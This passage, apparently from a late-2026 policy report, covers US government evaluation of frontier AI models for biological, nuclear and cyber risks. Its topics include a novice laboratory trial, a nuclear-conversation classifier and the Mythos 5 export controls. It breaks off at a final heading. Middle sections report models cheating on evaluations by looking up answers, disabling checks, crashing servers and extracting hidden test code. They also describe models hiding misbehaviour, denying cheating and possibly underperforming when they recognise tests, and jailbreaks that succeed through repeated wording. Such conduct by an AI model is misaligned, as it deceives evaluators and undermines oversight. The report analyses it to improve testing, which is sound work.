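Written questions cost little to use, and a computer can mark most of them. But Epoch AI compared three commonly used sets and found that they measure quite different things. WMDP asks textbook-style questions about hazardous knowledge. LAB-Bench draws on published information about general biology, and one part asks the model to spot errors that the test's designers inserted into public laboratory protocols. Epoch AI doubts that these errors resemble real mistakes, and an attacker could look up the correct protocol. The Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) tests the danger more directly because it asks about practical problems in work with viruses, including some that depend on tacit knowledge.

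According to Anthropic, Claude went from scoring below world-class experts on the VCT to scoring comfortably above them within a year. SecureBio, the biosecurity organisation that designed the test, later examined an unreleased model that outperformed every expert in the comparison. In June 2026 the heads of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI jointly called for laws against the use of AI to make bioweapons, and warned that AI systems "outperform PhD-level virologists" on many questions (Semafor's *AI executives make rare collective warning on bioweapons threat*).

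CAISI has been buying its own tests. In October 2025, it chose the contractor Signature Science to develop benchmarks for models' chemical and biological capabilities, with orders capped at $3 million in total (Signature Science, 2025). That cap is large for such a small office, but CAISI may have spent less.

The government's most detailed public results on the biological abilities of American models appear to date from late 2024. CAISI's predecessor tested an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 jointly with the British institute, but only the American side published its biological findings. NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic’s Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet* reports that Claude did about as well as rival models on multiple-choice research questions and usually did significantly worse than human experts. When the testers gave it bioinformatics software, which analyses biological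 data, its scores rose and sometimes passed those of the experts.

OpenAI's o1 also performed about as well as its rivals, and it improved when given the same kind of software, particularly on questions about DNA and protein sequences. Specialists from the National Institutes of Health and the Homeland Security Department helped with its biological tests (NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model*).

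The effect of the software is the most useful finding from these two exercises. Without it, the testers would have concluded that Claude was below expert level almost throughout. The other results are mainly of historical interest, because both models are now far behind the frontier and NIST called the findings preliminary. The testers had limited time, and in the Claude exercise they had to cover three other subjects besides biology (US AISI and UK AISI, 2024).

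### A trial with beginners in a real laboratory

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested directly whether models that beat virologists in an exam also help beginners in a laboratory. They recruited 153 people around Boston with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, and gave them an equipped laboratory for 39 four-hour sessions between June and August 2025. They randomly assigned 77 people to have access to the internet and the latest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and the other 76 to have the internet without AI. The developers' safety classifiers were off for the trial, which removed one reason a model might not help.

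The five tasks stood in for the process of making a virus from a known genetic sequence, with a harmless virus as the product. They ranged from measuring small volumes of liquid to growing cells and producing the virus. Participants received a goal for each task but no protocol or teaching, and had to choose their materials from an inventory that included irrelevant ones. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group had submitted them. The researchers had registered their main measure in advance, the number of people who completed the three core tasks.

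Only nine people succeeded, four of the 77 with AI (5.2%) and five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The difference of one person could easily be due to chance. Both rates were far lower than anyone had expected.

| Completion of the three core tasks | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers' assumption when planning the trial | 18.8% | 40.4% |
| Forecast by specialists and superforecasters | 12.0% | 27.0% |
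| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The specialists and forecasters had expected AI to more than double the success rate, so the result should lower confidence in such predictions. It is much weaker evidence that the models gave no help, because the 95% confidence interval runs from about a quarter of the internet group's success rate to 2.6 times that rate. Hong and colleagues calculated that their trial would have had only about a 36% chance of detecting a true doubling of the odds of success.

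The other measures point to a modest benefit. In the cell-growing task, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the internet group, a gap that narrowly missed statistical significance. The gap was significant among the 128 people who attended at least 35 sessions (79.7% against 62.5%). That result warrants caution mainly because it was one of several comparisons, and the others showed no significant difference. Leaving out people who quit can also distort a trial, but the two groups lost nearly equal numbers. The AI group also had higher completion on 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked.

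The planned analysis had been uninformative, so after seeing the data the researchers combined all five tasks in one statistical model. They estimated that AI made success on a typical task of this kind about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The interval is wide and includes 1, which would mean no effect, but the estimate is a reasonable best guess about how much mid-2025 models helped beginners.

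The participants' records help explain the gap between the exam scores and the laboratory results. In the DNA assembly task, the models often gave wrong sequences and recommended the wrong materials, mistakes that a beginner may not notice. Exam questions, by contrast, come from experts who know the technical terms and what to ask. Two in five people in the AI group never showed a model an image of their work. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, probably because a video can show how to handle cells better than text can.

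Later models could produce a different result. GPT-5 was released on August 7, only about two weeks before the trial ended, and the trial included no models released after it. Some newer systems specialise in biology and make fewer of the errors that held the participants back. People are also getting better at using AI, and these participants had only four hours of training. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as an estimate of the worst case.

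The trial also left out buying materials, setting up a laboratory and joining the separate steps into one project. A real attacker would have to do all of these, so even a high success rate would not have shown that beginners could make a weapon. But a model might be especially good at planning and purchasing, and the trial could not detect such help. It did not include trained scientists, who are better able to catch a model's errors.

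The Frontier Model Forum, the AI companies' industry body, was one of the trial's two funders and had a representative on the advisory board. This is unlikely to have influenced the findings, because the trial was registered in advance and its results were assessed blind.

An agency could not repeat such a trial within the 30 days of early access, since the laboratory work alone took eight weeks. It could instead run question sets on the new model and use trials of earlier models to judge what the scores mean for real people. That would work only if someone kept running the trials.

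### Red-teaming by nuclear specialists

The Energy Department's National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) has staff who are legally allowed to know the correct answers to sensitive questions about nuclear weapons. In April 2024 it began working with Anthropic to assess whether Claude could contribute to the spread of nuclear weapons. Its staff spent a year red-teaming Claude models in a secure environment. Neither the NNSA nor Anthropic has published the findings, so the public cannot tell how much Claude could have helped a weapons programme.

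The work did produce a public tool. The NNSA listed signs that distinguish worrying conversations about weapons from harmless ones about energy, medicine or policy, and kept the list at a classification level that let it share the contents with Anthropic. The company turned the list into a classifier, an AI system that sorts conversations much as a spam filter sorts email. Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025) reported its launch on August 21, 2025.

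Testing the classifier was awkward because the NNSA could not share secrets and Anthropic did not want to share its users' conversations. Anthropic instead generated artificial prompts (more than 300, according to FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk*), and the NNSA checked the classifier's labels. The classifier flagged 94.8% of the worrying prompts and none of the harmless ones. Overall, 96.2% of its labels were correct.

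These figures are weaker evidence of the classifier's accuracy than they seem. They imply that nearly three-quarters of the prompts were worrying, which would leave only about 80 harmless ones. A classifier that wrongly flags almost 4% of harmless conversations would still have about a one in 20 chance of flagging none of those 80. Harmless conversations also vastly outnumber worrying ones in real use. Suppose that one in every 1,000 nuclear conversations is worrying and that the classifier wrongly flags 1% of the rest. Out of 100,000 conversations, it would correctly flag about 95 of the 100 worrying ones and wrongly flag about 1,000 harmless ones, so fewer than one in ten flagged conversations would be worrying.

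The classifier raised some false alarms when Anthropic tried it on a share of Claude's traffic. News from the Middle East led many people to ask about nuclear weapons, and the classifier flagged some of their conversations. A second system, which reviews flagged conversations as a group, correctly labelled them harmless. The classifier also caught the company's own red-teamers, who did not know it was running. That is encouraging, although the red-teamers were writing deliberately alarming prompts, which are easier to catch than those of a careful spy.

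The classifier is a safeguard that resulted from an assessment. It examines users' requests and does not measure what information the model can provide. It works only where the developer runs the model.

### Who does this work in late 2026

CAISI has the main responsibility for biological and chemical tests, under the AI Action Plan and its own mission statement. That statement does not list nuclear weapons among its examples, but the TRAINS Taskforce has covered nuclear security since it began.

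| Risk | Main government testers | Official threshold | Public evidence of testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber | NSA (classified) and CAISI (unclassified) | Yes, but classified | CAISI's evaluations of Chinese models |
| Biological | CAISI, with specialists from other agencies | None announced | The two joint tests of 2024, and a July 2026 test of which questions GLM-5.2 would answer |
| Chemical | CAISI | None announced | The 2025 agreement for benchmarks |
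| Nuclear | NNSA and the national laboratories | None announced | The red-teaming of Claude and the classifier |

CAISI could easily lose its ability to do this work. In *Opportunities to Strengthen U.S. Biosecurity from AI-Enabled Bioterrorism*, the think tank CSIS calls CAISI's biosecurity testing "unique and urgently needed" and warns that the administration's proposed budget cuts put it at risk. Steph Guerra, a biologist who built up the government's capacity at NIST to test models for national-security risks, has since left for the research organisation RAND, as she explains in RAND's *Biosecurity in the AI Era* (2026).

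At its first meeting, in October 2026, the Super Intelligence Force commissioned a report on biosecurity and other risks from the President's Council of Advisers on Science and Technology, according to NDTV. David Sacks leads the council, which plans to consult experts including Nobel laureates (Asianet Newsable). The council can draw on these experts to judge how serious the risk is, but it has no announced role in testing models. The Force also set up committees on incident reporting, critical infrastructure and law enforcement. In an interview after the meeting, its chairman, Jay Clayton, spoke mostly about cyber threats.

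### Whether this leaves a gap

The written rules leave a gap on biological, chemical and nuclear risks, because the threshold in Executive Order 14409 covers only cyber ability. The order's section on criminals, as published in the Federal Register, is also limited to people who use AI to break into computers. The unpublished framework may be broader.

This may matter less than it seems. CAISI can already test for biological and chemical risks under its agreements, and the covered-model label would add no power to stop a release. The leading developers also have their own biological and chemical thresholds. The laboratory trial found at most a modest benefit for beginners, which is weak support for a new government trigger. A badly drawn trigger could also do harm. The Belfer Center at Harvard points out that overreaching rules could slow American medical research as well as AI.

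Some of the best defences also work regardless of what a model can do, because an attacker who has learned a procedure still needs materials. The AI Action Plan would require institutions with federal research funding to order synthetic DNA and RNA only from suppliers that screen the sequences and verify their customers, according to Hopkins' *Biosecurity Guide to the AI Action Plan*. These checks could hinder even an attacker using an open-weight model.

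The administration also has little interest in new rules in general. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, whose department helped design the cyber framework, called AI leaders' warnings about existential risk alarmist and said the companies were responsible (The Straits Times' *US AI task force, led by Jay Clayton*).

Many biosecurity specialists still want firmer measures. Panjabi (2026), in *I served as the White House’s top biosecurity official*, argues that voluntary safeguards are not enough and that the government needs clear triggers for action before a crisis. SecureBio's *Preparing for the “Bio Mythos” Moment* argues for such measures by citing the events of spring 2026, when early access to Mythos gave defenders time to repair their systems. They had that time only because Anthropic chose to offer early access, and a model with equally dangerous biological skills might come from a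 less careful developer.

Time matters even more in biology than in cyber, because companies can often patch a software flaw within days, while a new vaccine takes months at best. Guerra (2026), in *Newly created viruses are a warning*, therefore wants several layers of defence in place before AI-enabled bioweapons are an undeniable possibility. Her example is an experiment in which scientists used AI models to design entirely new viruses. These viruses infect bacteria, not people, so the experiment doesn't prove that anyone could design a human pathogen this way. But waiting for that proof would be unwise, since the most convincing proof would be an attack.

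The government has testers for biological risks but no public rule for what should happen after a worrying result. A sensible rule would be hard to write because biology has no equivalent of the cyber threshold, which officials can define as the completion of a particular simulated attack. Models have already outscored experts on the best question set, but the largest trial was inconclusive about whether that makes a difference in the laboratory. With evidence this uncertain, a threshold that triggered a longer study and an early warning to health agencies would be easier to justify than one that blocked a release.

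Proposals for filling this gap differ on who should do it. The Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense, a group of former senior policymakers, wants the government to invest in testing models and their safeguards together with industry (Atlantic Council's *AI is the next major biodefense tech priority*). The Belfer Center proposes that government-licensed private auditors check developers against technical standards from NIST or CAISI. That would spread the work beyond one small office, but auditors would need access to dangerous knowledge, which most of them could not legally have in the case of nuclear weapons.

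CSIS proposes extending CAISI's testing to the specialised biological design tools, with help from the TRAINS Taskforce. This would be largely new work because many of these tools produce genetic sequences instead of text, so testers cannot give them an exam or watch a beginner chat with them. The 2025 trial also did not study trained scientists, who are the people most likely to benefit from these tools.

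## From test results to a judgement of threat

A test score records what a model did under particular conditions, while a threat assessment forecasts what people will do with it. According to NIST (2026), CAISI's national-security evaluations assess dual-use capabilities, which have both harmless and harmful uses, in cyber, chemistry and biology. These evaluations provide evidence about the model, but the forecast also requires evidence about attackers and their targets, much of which only intelligence agencies, police and security companies have.

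### The steps between a score and a threat

An assessor first has to decide who would use the model and for what. A foreign intelligence service may want to stay inside a network for years, while a ransomware gang announces itself as soon as it has locked the victim's files. GPT-6 Astra's 52% score on avoiding detection in Irregular's tests is therefore a bigger drawback for the intelligence service than for the gang.

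An attack is also a series of steps, and a model can help most at the step where the attacker usually fails. Suppose a beginner has a 10% chance of getting into a company's network, a 5% chance of reaching its customer database from there, and an 80% chance of selling the data. The chances multiply, so the crime succeeds 0.4% of the time. A model that raises the chance of reaching the database to 30% raises the total to 2.4%, while one that made the sale certain would raise it only to 0.5%. An experienced gang that already reaches the database half the time would gain no skill from a model that manages 30%, though the model might save the gang some work.

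Measuring uplift requires an estimate of what an attacker could do without the model, which benchmarks rarely provide. Scale AI, a company that builds tests and training data, worked with CAISI on DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions, partly to study how much help a novice could get. FedScoop reported in October 2026 that the roughly 30 frontier models Scale tested were generally about 50% accurate, and that the best reached about 67%. These scores don't measure how much better a novice does with a model than with a textbook. In the 2025 laboratory trial, high exam scores had not led to a clear benefit for beginners.

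Safeguards matter because they may keep most customers from using an ability that a closed model has. But on DualChem, models usually answered even when they had recognised a question as potentially dual-use. The AI safety company Gray Swan found in December that protections against chemical and biological misuse weakened under sustained pressure, according to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*. Even if a model refuses a dangerous request 95% of the time, someone who tries 20 wordings has a 64% chance of getting an answer, assuming each attempt is independent. Account controls can lower that figure by shutting the user out before the twentieth try.

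The forecast also depends on how many people can access the model and on what defenders gain from it, both of which can matter as much as the test score.

### A worked example

GPT-5.5 completed a simulated attack on a company network in 3 of 10 runs on the British range, so the best estimate of its success rate is 30%. At that rate, an attacker who makes five independent attempts has an 83% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.7^5).

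With only ten runs, though, luck could have affected the result a lot. The 95% exact confidence interval, the range of success rates that could plausibly have produced it, is about 7% to 65%.

An invented case illustrates what that range means for a forecast. In it, 100 gangs each get a foothold in five company networks a year. Without the model, they steal the data from 5% of those 500 networks, or 25 a year. The table shows what happens if every gang uses the model and makes one attempt on each network.

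| True success rate | Chance of at least one success in five tries | Thefts per year | Extra thefts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7% | 30% | 35 | 10 |
| 30% | 83% | 150 | 125 |
| 65% | Over 99% | 325 | 300 |

Sampling error alone gives the forecast a range of 10 to 300 extra thefts. Safeguards and defenders also affect it. If account checks kept 90 of the 100 gangs away from the model, the middle estimate would fall from 125 extra thefts to about 12. If every gang had the model but defenders had first used it to close the route in half of the networks, the estimate would fall to 50. If the true rate were 7%, the same defensive work would cut total thefts from 25 a year to about 18, even though every gang had the model.

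A run of failures is also weaker evidence than it looks. If a model fails 30 times out of 30, its true success rate could still be about 10%, because a model with that rate would fail all 30 runs about 4% of the time. At a 10% success rate, an attacker who tried 20 times would have an 88% chance of succeeding at least once. Testers would need about 300 straight failures to rule out a rate of 1%. The median cost of a GPT-6.2 Astra run on the hardest British range is $168, so 300 runs would cost about $50,000. CAISI could afford this for one important test, but not for every test of every model.

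The 83% figure depends on the tries being independent, and they may not be. A model could have a 30% chance against every network, or it could always beat 30% of networks and never beat the rest. The average success rate is the same, but trying again helps only in the first case. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) makes a similar point about ordinary users, who can plan around an agent that always fails the same tasks but not around one that fails unpredictably. An attacker who can easily retry would find the unpredictable agent more useful.

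The Princeton researchers ran each task five times to tell the two patterns apart. Across 14 models released between early 2024 and late 2025, they found that accuracy had risen steadily while reliability had barely improved. Unreliability is a problem for a business that wants to automate its accounts, but it offers little protection against criminals who need to succeed only once. Retrying is riskier on a monitored network, where a failed attempt can alert the defenders.

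### Why a result can be too low

Weak elicitation can hide a model's abilities. In July 2026, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government testing bodies to which the United States belongs, published guidance on elicitation in *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*. The paper treats elicitation as a series of experiments in which testers adjust the prompt, the reasoning effort and other settings, and record what each change did.

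Testers should make these adjustments on different tasks from the ones they use for the final score. Otherwise they may tune the setup to those particular tasks and overstate the model's ability. As a rule of thumb, the network suggests two to five tasks for early exploration, 70% to 80% of the tasks for tuning, and 20% to 30% for the final score, but it puts more weight on the absolute number of tasks. A small security test is hard to split this way. ExploitBench has 41 tasks, so the final score would rest on 8 to 12 of them, and a single task would move it by about 10 percentage points.

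Some low scores have more mundane causes. A company that hosts a model may run a compressed version or accept only shorter inputs, and a software fault can weaken the model without causing an obvious error. Testers can catch some of these problems by comparing a few early results with the developer's own figures. The short access period makes all of this harder, because every experiment uses up part of the 30 days.

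A model may also behave differently when it recognises a test. If it refused requests it would normally answer, or did worse on purpose, its score would understate the danger, and assessors could not correct the score without knowing by how much. METR (2026) saw GPT-5.6 Sol reason about the evaluation environment and show substantial awareness of its situation. Testers can spot this awareness when the model mentions it in its chain of thought, the reasoning text it writes before answering. But a model can recognise a test without mentioning it, and the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science regards measuring that kind of awareness as an open research problem.

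METR was somewhat reassured that GPT-5.6 Sol cheated and concealed misbehaviour fairly openly, because this suggested that OpenAI would also notice worse tendencies. A future model with a much cleaner record could be more worrying, since it might have learned to avoid detection. Mantas Mazeika of the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, similarly told IT Brew, in *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’*, that training may inadvertently teach models to hide misbehaviour. If he is right, clean transcripts will become weaker evidence of good behaviour over time.

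### Why a result can be too high

A model can score well because it saw the questions in training or looked up the answers during the test. Scale AI caught models using search tools to find benchmark answers. When it blocked Hugging Face, a website that hosts many benchmarks, the models' performance fell by about 15%, according to CAISI's *AI models can cheat on evaluations?*. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University and Anthropic made versions of common benchmarks that nobody could solve honestly. Some leading models cheated in most cases, and more capable models generally cheated more.

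In 2025, CAISI searched the records of its past tests for cases of models cheating. Hamin and Edelman's *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations* defines cheating as exploiting a gap between what a task is meant to measure and how the testers built it. The paper divides cheating into solution contamination, in which the model finds the answer somewhere, and grader gaming, in which the model satisfies the automatic scoring without doing the intended work.

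| CAISI's test | What models did | Share of runs that succeeded by cheating (minimum) |
|---|---|---|
| Cybench (hacking puzzles) | Searched the internet for answers and walkthroughs | 0.3% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software bugs) | Looked up or installed newer versions of the code | 0.1% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Switched off the checks that would have caught a wrong answer | 0.2% |
| CVE-Bench (known software flaws) | Crashed the server instead of exploiting the flaw | 4.8% |

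Most of these rates are too small to change a conclusion. The exception is CVE-Bench, where a distortion of almost 5 percentage points could reverse a close comparison between two models. The rates are minimums from 2025 or earlier, so they are a poor guide to how often newer models cheat.

The CVE-Bench case shows why an assessor needs to know how a model succeeded. The model used a generic denial-of-service attack, which overwhelms a server, and did not show the skill that the task was meant to measure. CAISI was therefore right not to count the success as proof of that skill. A hospital whose server crashed would still suffer harm, but many criminals can already carry out this kind of attack, so the uplift would be small.

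To find cheating, CAISI has AI models read the transcripts and flag suspicious runs for people to check. CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* reports that it helped to start with AI reviewers that flagged too many runs, because false alarms are easier to remove than missed cases are to find. The reviewers did better when given the intended solution. CAISI also rewrote unclear rules. On CVE-Bench, a model may now download the target's source code, as a human researcher would, but fails if it crashes the server without using the specified flaw.

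Asking a model whether it cheated is no substitute for reading the transcript. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reported in July that most of the five frontier models the British institute caught cheating did not admit it when asked.

Some of the remedies can push a result too low. CAISI now runs its coding tests offline, and in cyber tests it lets models only install software and visit approved websites. This makes comparisons fairer, but real attackers can use the whole internet. CAISI recognises the trade-off and plans to keep monitoring how models try to use the internet. For a threat assessment, it might make sense to run a second version of the tests with open internet access and private tasks, so that the model could search freely without finding the answers.

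Cheating also distorts comparisons between models because some cheat far more than others. On the Center for AI Safety's CheatBench in October 2026, the probability of cheating was 11% for Claude Opus 5.5, 39% for Muse Spark 1.3 and 78% for Grok. In December, Gray Swan's tracker showed rates of 0.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra, 4.1% for Opus 5.5 and 50.9% for Grok 4.7. Opus cheated much less than Grok on both, but the gap between its two rates shows how much a cheating rate depends on the tasks. An agency therefore can't use one benchmark's cheating rate to correct scores on another.

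A simulation without defenders can overstate the danger even if the model follows every rule. The British ranges had this weakness. Nobody knows how many points to deduct for the missing defenders, so assessors should instead make a narrower claim about the kind of target at risk.

### Three estimates for one model

METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 shows how much can depend on a single scoring decision. The model cheated more often than any public model METR had evaluated with its standard agent software. In one task it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. In others it hid exploits in its intermediate submissions to learn about tests it was not supposed to see. METR used three methods to calculate the model's time horizon, which is the length of task it completes half the time.

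| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out the attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | Not given; far beyond the reliable range |

The upper limit of 11,400 hours is more than five years of full-time work. The interval is so wide because excluding the cheating attempts left METR with no data on several of the most informative long tasks. Long tasks were already scarce, as The Decoder reports that only 5 of the 228 tasks in METR's set take 16 hours or longer.

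METR did not consider any of the three numbers a robust measurement. Which one comes closest depends on the threat. Counting cheating as failure makes sense when judging whether the model can do long software projects honestly. For cyber risk, the same rule may discard useful evidence, because extracting hidden code is a skill an intruder would want. But an assessor should not count the cheating as full success either, because a weakness in a test environment may be much easier to exploit than a bank's defences.

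METR still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol was not significantly beyond the state of the art in software and research tasks and could not fully automate AI research. It based this on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. The conclusion is plausible, but the trend is weak evidence against a sudden jump, because a jump would depart from the trend. The other scores came from OpenAI, which also had a legal right to block conclusions that relied on its private information. METR says OpenAI's review did not change the report's conclusions. The report is still a good example to follow for uncertain assessments, because readers can see all three results and the separate grounds for the judgement.

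### What NIST's guidance asks for

NIST has published guidance on both running tests and analysing the results. The first document, draft AI 800-2, covers automated benchmarks and came out in January 2026. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* describes it as voluntary, preliminary advice that draws on CAISI's work with leading American developers. The international guidance of July still cited the draft.

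Under AI 800-2, testers should start by writing down what they want to measure, how someone will use the result, and whether the benchmark measures the ability directly or only something related to it. According to Smith (2026), in *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices*, they should report uncertainty through confidence intervals or standard errors and avoid claims that go beyond what the benchmark covers. Princeton's comment adds that the draft encourages testers to consider publishing results for individual tasks and treats releasing transcripts as an emerging practice. It also notes that a high-stakes risk assessment may focus on best-case or worst-case behaviour instead of the average. In a misuse assessment, that could mean reporting whether any of several attempts succeeded.

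The Princeton researchers want the final version to treat reliability as a separate goal, tested through repeated runs, reworded instructions and deliberate software faults. They also want testers to report how serious each failure is. These additions would be most useful to an agency that plans to use a model. They would also help with threat assessment, because an attack that works only with one exact prompt is less likely to spread than one that works with many.

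The second document, AI 800-3, is about statistics. It separates accuracy on a benchmark from accuracy on similar questions, and it introduces a method that splits the variation in results into differences between questions and inconsistency on the same question. NIST applied the method to two sets of reasoning problems on which models averaged about 83%. On one set, which asked about simple tables, the models were fairly consistent on each question but did much better on some questions than on others. On the other, which asked whether arguments were logically valid, they were more likely to get the same question right once and wrong the next time. Analysing a security benchmark this way could show whether an attacker would gain much from trying again.

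The method can often give a narrower margin of error than a simple average does from the same data, but it needs more assumptions, which NIST wants testers to disclose. It cannot account for an attacker unlike any the testers considered, or for a benchmark that measures the wrong skill.

Neither document explains how to turn a test score into a judgement of threat. The international network's guidance leaves out uplift studies, tests of safeguards and the interpretation of results. *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026), which NIST released in August as draft AI 200-2, comes closer by describing a structured way to assess an AI system's real-world impact. NIST took comments on the draft until October 6. The framework is for AI applications in general, so an agency would still need facts about attackers to assess threats with it.

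### What a sound assessment would state

A reader should be able to follow an assessment from the test to the judgement and see where it could be wrong. The table lists what that requires, with the clearest example from the assessments that CAISI and its predecessor have published.

| What to state | Clearest published example |
|---|---|
| Budget, tools and safeguards during the test | The token limits and safeguard settings for GLM-5.2 |
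| Number of runs and margin of error | The margins on V4 Pro's combined score and on GLM-5.2's ExploitBench score |
| Cheating, and signs that the model recognised the test | Cheating rates for three benchmarks, in a separate study |
| Attacker, target and hardest step | Kimi K3's threat to small, poorly defended networks when someone directs it and gives it a way in |
| Uplift over other means | Comparisons with other models and, in 2024, with human experts |
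| Who can get the model | The warning that users can remove an open-weight model's refusals |
| What defenders gain | No clear example |
| Confidence in the judgement, and what would change it | Partial; the 2024 biology findings carried a warning that they were preliminary |

CAISI is better at measuring models than at connecting those measurements to a threat. Its comparison of GLM-5.2 with Opus 4.6 answers part of the uplift question, because an attacker who already has an equally good model gains little from another, but it does not show how much either model adds to a person's own skill. The joint finding on Kimi K3 comes closest to a threat assessment because it specifies a type of target and the help the model would need, but it includes no estimate of how many attackers could provide that help.

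Some of these omissions may be justified. Naming the step where attackers usually fail could help them, and intelligence about a particular group often has to stay secret. Those reasons do not apply to the number of runs, the margin of error or the treatment of cheating.

The larger problem is that most assessments published since the joint tests of 2024 have been of Chinese models. The NSA's judgements about covered frontier models may contain everything in the table, but outsiders cannot check whether they do.

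## From findings to decisions

No official has to act on a CAISI assessment, and CAISI cannot order a developer to do anything. It can share its findings with the developer, other officials or the public. Other parts of the government can then stop using the model, ask the developer to limit its release, or require an export licence for it. In June 2026, the Commerce Department required export licences for two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. This case has the fullest public record of how the government restricts an American model, although much of it comes from Anthropic.

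### The available responses

| Response | Does it bind the developer? | Example from 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Advise the developer | No | CAISI tested Fable 5's safeguards before and after Anthropic changed them, according to Anthropic |
| Brief other officials | No | CAISI's director held technical meetings with Anthropic and administration officials |
| Publish an assessment | No | The July reports on GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 |
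| Stop using the model | No, but the developer loses a customer | The Pentagon's phase-out of Anthropic's tools |
| Ask for a limited release | Not formally | OpenAI's GPT-5.6 |
| Require an export licence | Yes | Mythos 5 and Fable 5 |

Advice can be enough when the developer agrees there is a problem, because the developer can add a filter or retrain the model. Officials can also act without any test result. In the dispute over military use of Claude, Trump and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth set a six-month phase-out of Anthropic's tools, as Tom's Hardware reported in May. A federal judge called the Pentagon's labeling of the company as a supply-chain risk "Orwellian".

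### Mythos 5 and Fable 5 in June 2026

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on June 9. They share one underlying model, which the company says can find and exploit software flaws better than any other model. Fable 5 went to the general public with heavy safeguards, including classifiers that block requests for hacking help. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to trusted partners in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for defensive cybersecurity, according to the company's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).

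In the weeks before the launch, the US government, the British institute and private testers had joined Anthropic in attacking Fable's safeguards for thousands of hours in total. None of them found a universal jailbreak, a single method that unlocks a wide range of hacking abilities, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026).

Researchers at Amazon found a narrower method of prompting Fable to identify several software vulnerabilities, and in one case it also wrote code showing how to exploit one. The administration maintains that Amazon raised its concerns and that Anthropic failed to respond seriously, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026).

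At 5:21 p.m. on Friday, June 12, Anthropic received a letter signed by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. From then on, it needed a licence before any foreign national, including its own foreign employees, could use either model in the United States or abroad. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for every customer. A US official confirmed that the Commerce Department had sent the letter, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026).

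Two weeks of talks followed. Transformer reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and the president's chief of staff, Susie Wiles, pressed the Commerce Department to help Anthropic reopen access. Anthropic meanwhile trained a new classifier, which the company says blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also stops harmless coding requests more often.

On June 26 Lutnick wrote that the talks had "yielded significant progress". He dropped the Mythos 5 licence requirement for a list of approved organisations, reserved the right to change the list "at any time", and left Fable 5 restricted. He withdrew the remaining controls on June 30, in a letter quoted in Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). Fable 5 returned the next day.

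Mythos 5, the model with weaker safeguards, came back first. That order makes sense if officials cared mostly about who had access, because Mythos 5 went to known organisations that operate or defend critical infrastructure, while Fable 5 was open to the public. After the controls ended, Anthropic kept coordinating with the government on which further partners would get Mythos 5.

### The legal power behind the letter

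The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) uses "is-informed" letters to tell a company privately that it needs a licence for certain exports. BIS has regularly sent them to American chip firms about particular Chinese customers, and public restrictions often follow, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*. The letter to Anthropic was far broader because it covered every foreign national in the world.

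Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes the two legal grounds Lutnick cited. Section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act lets the department place interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. Section 744.22(b) of the export regulations lets BIS require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military-intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia.

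Both grounds depend on treating the use of a model over the internet as an export, which looks like the weakest part of the government's case. BIS had said in advisory opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that such use was not an export, and those opinions were still on its website in June. Congress was also considering a bill, the Remote Access Security Act, to give BIS power over remote access, which suggests that lawmakers thought BIS lacked that power.

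The other parts are also open to challenge. Export law defines controlled "technology" as information needed to develop, produce or use something else, and Lutnick's letter did not identify what that was. The military-intelligence rule applies to named countries, so it is an odd basis for keeping the models from a Canadian. Mayer Brown accepts that the concern about foreign intelligence services had a factual basis in the reported hacking abilities, but found no precedent for a worldwide requirement on those grounds.

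Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued to overturn the order. The controls have been withdrawn, so the court may have little to decide. If so, the next developer to receive such a letter would face the same legal uncertainty. Mayer Brown suggests a more predictable method: BIS could identify the technical characteristics that concern it and publish a temporary control on every model that has them.

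The private letter's main advantage was speed. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told a House hearing in July that the Commerce Department had not sent the letter for interagency review and did not have to. Ordinary licence applications also go to the State, Defense and Energy departments. Representative Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, objected that the administration was making major policy through private letters to single companies (S&P Global, 2026).

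### Whether the evidence justified the controls

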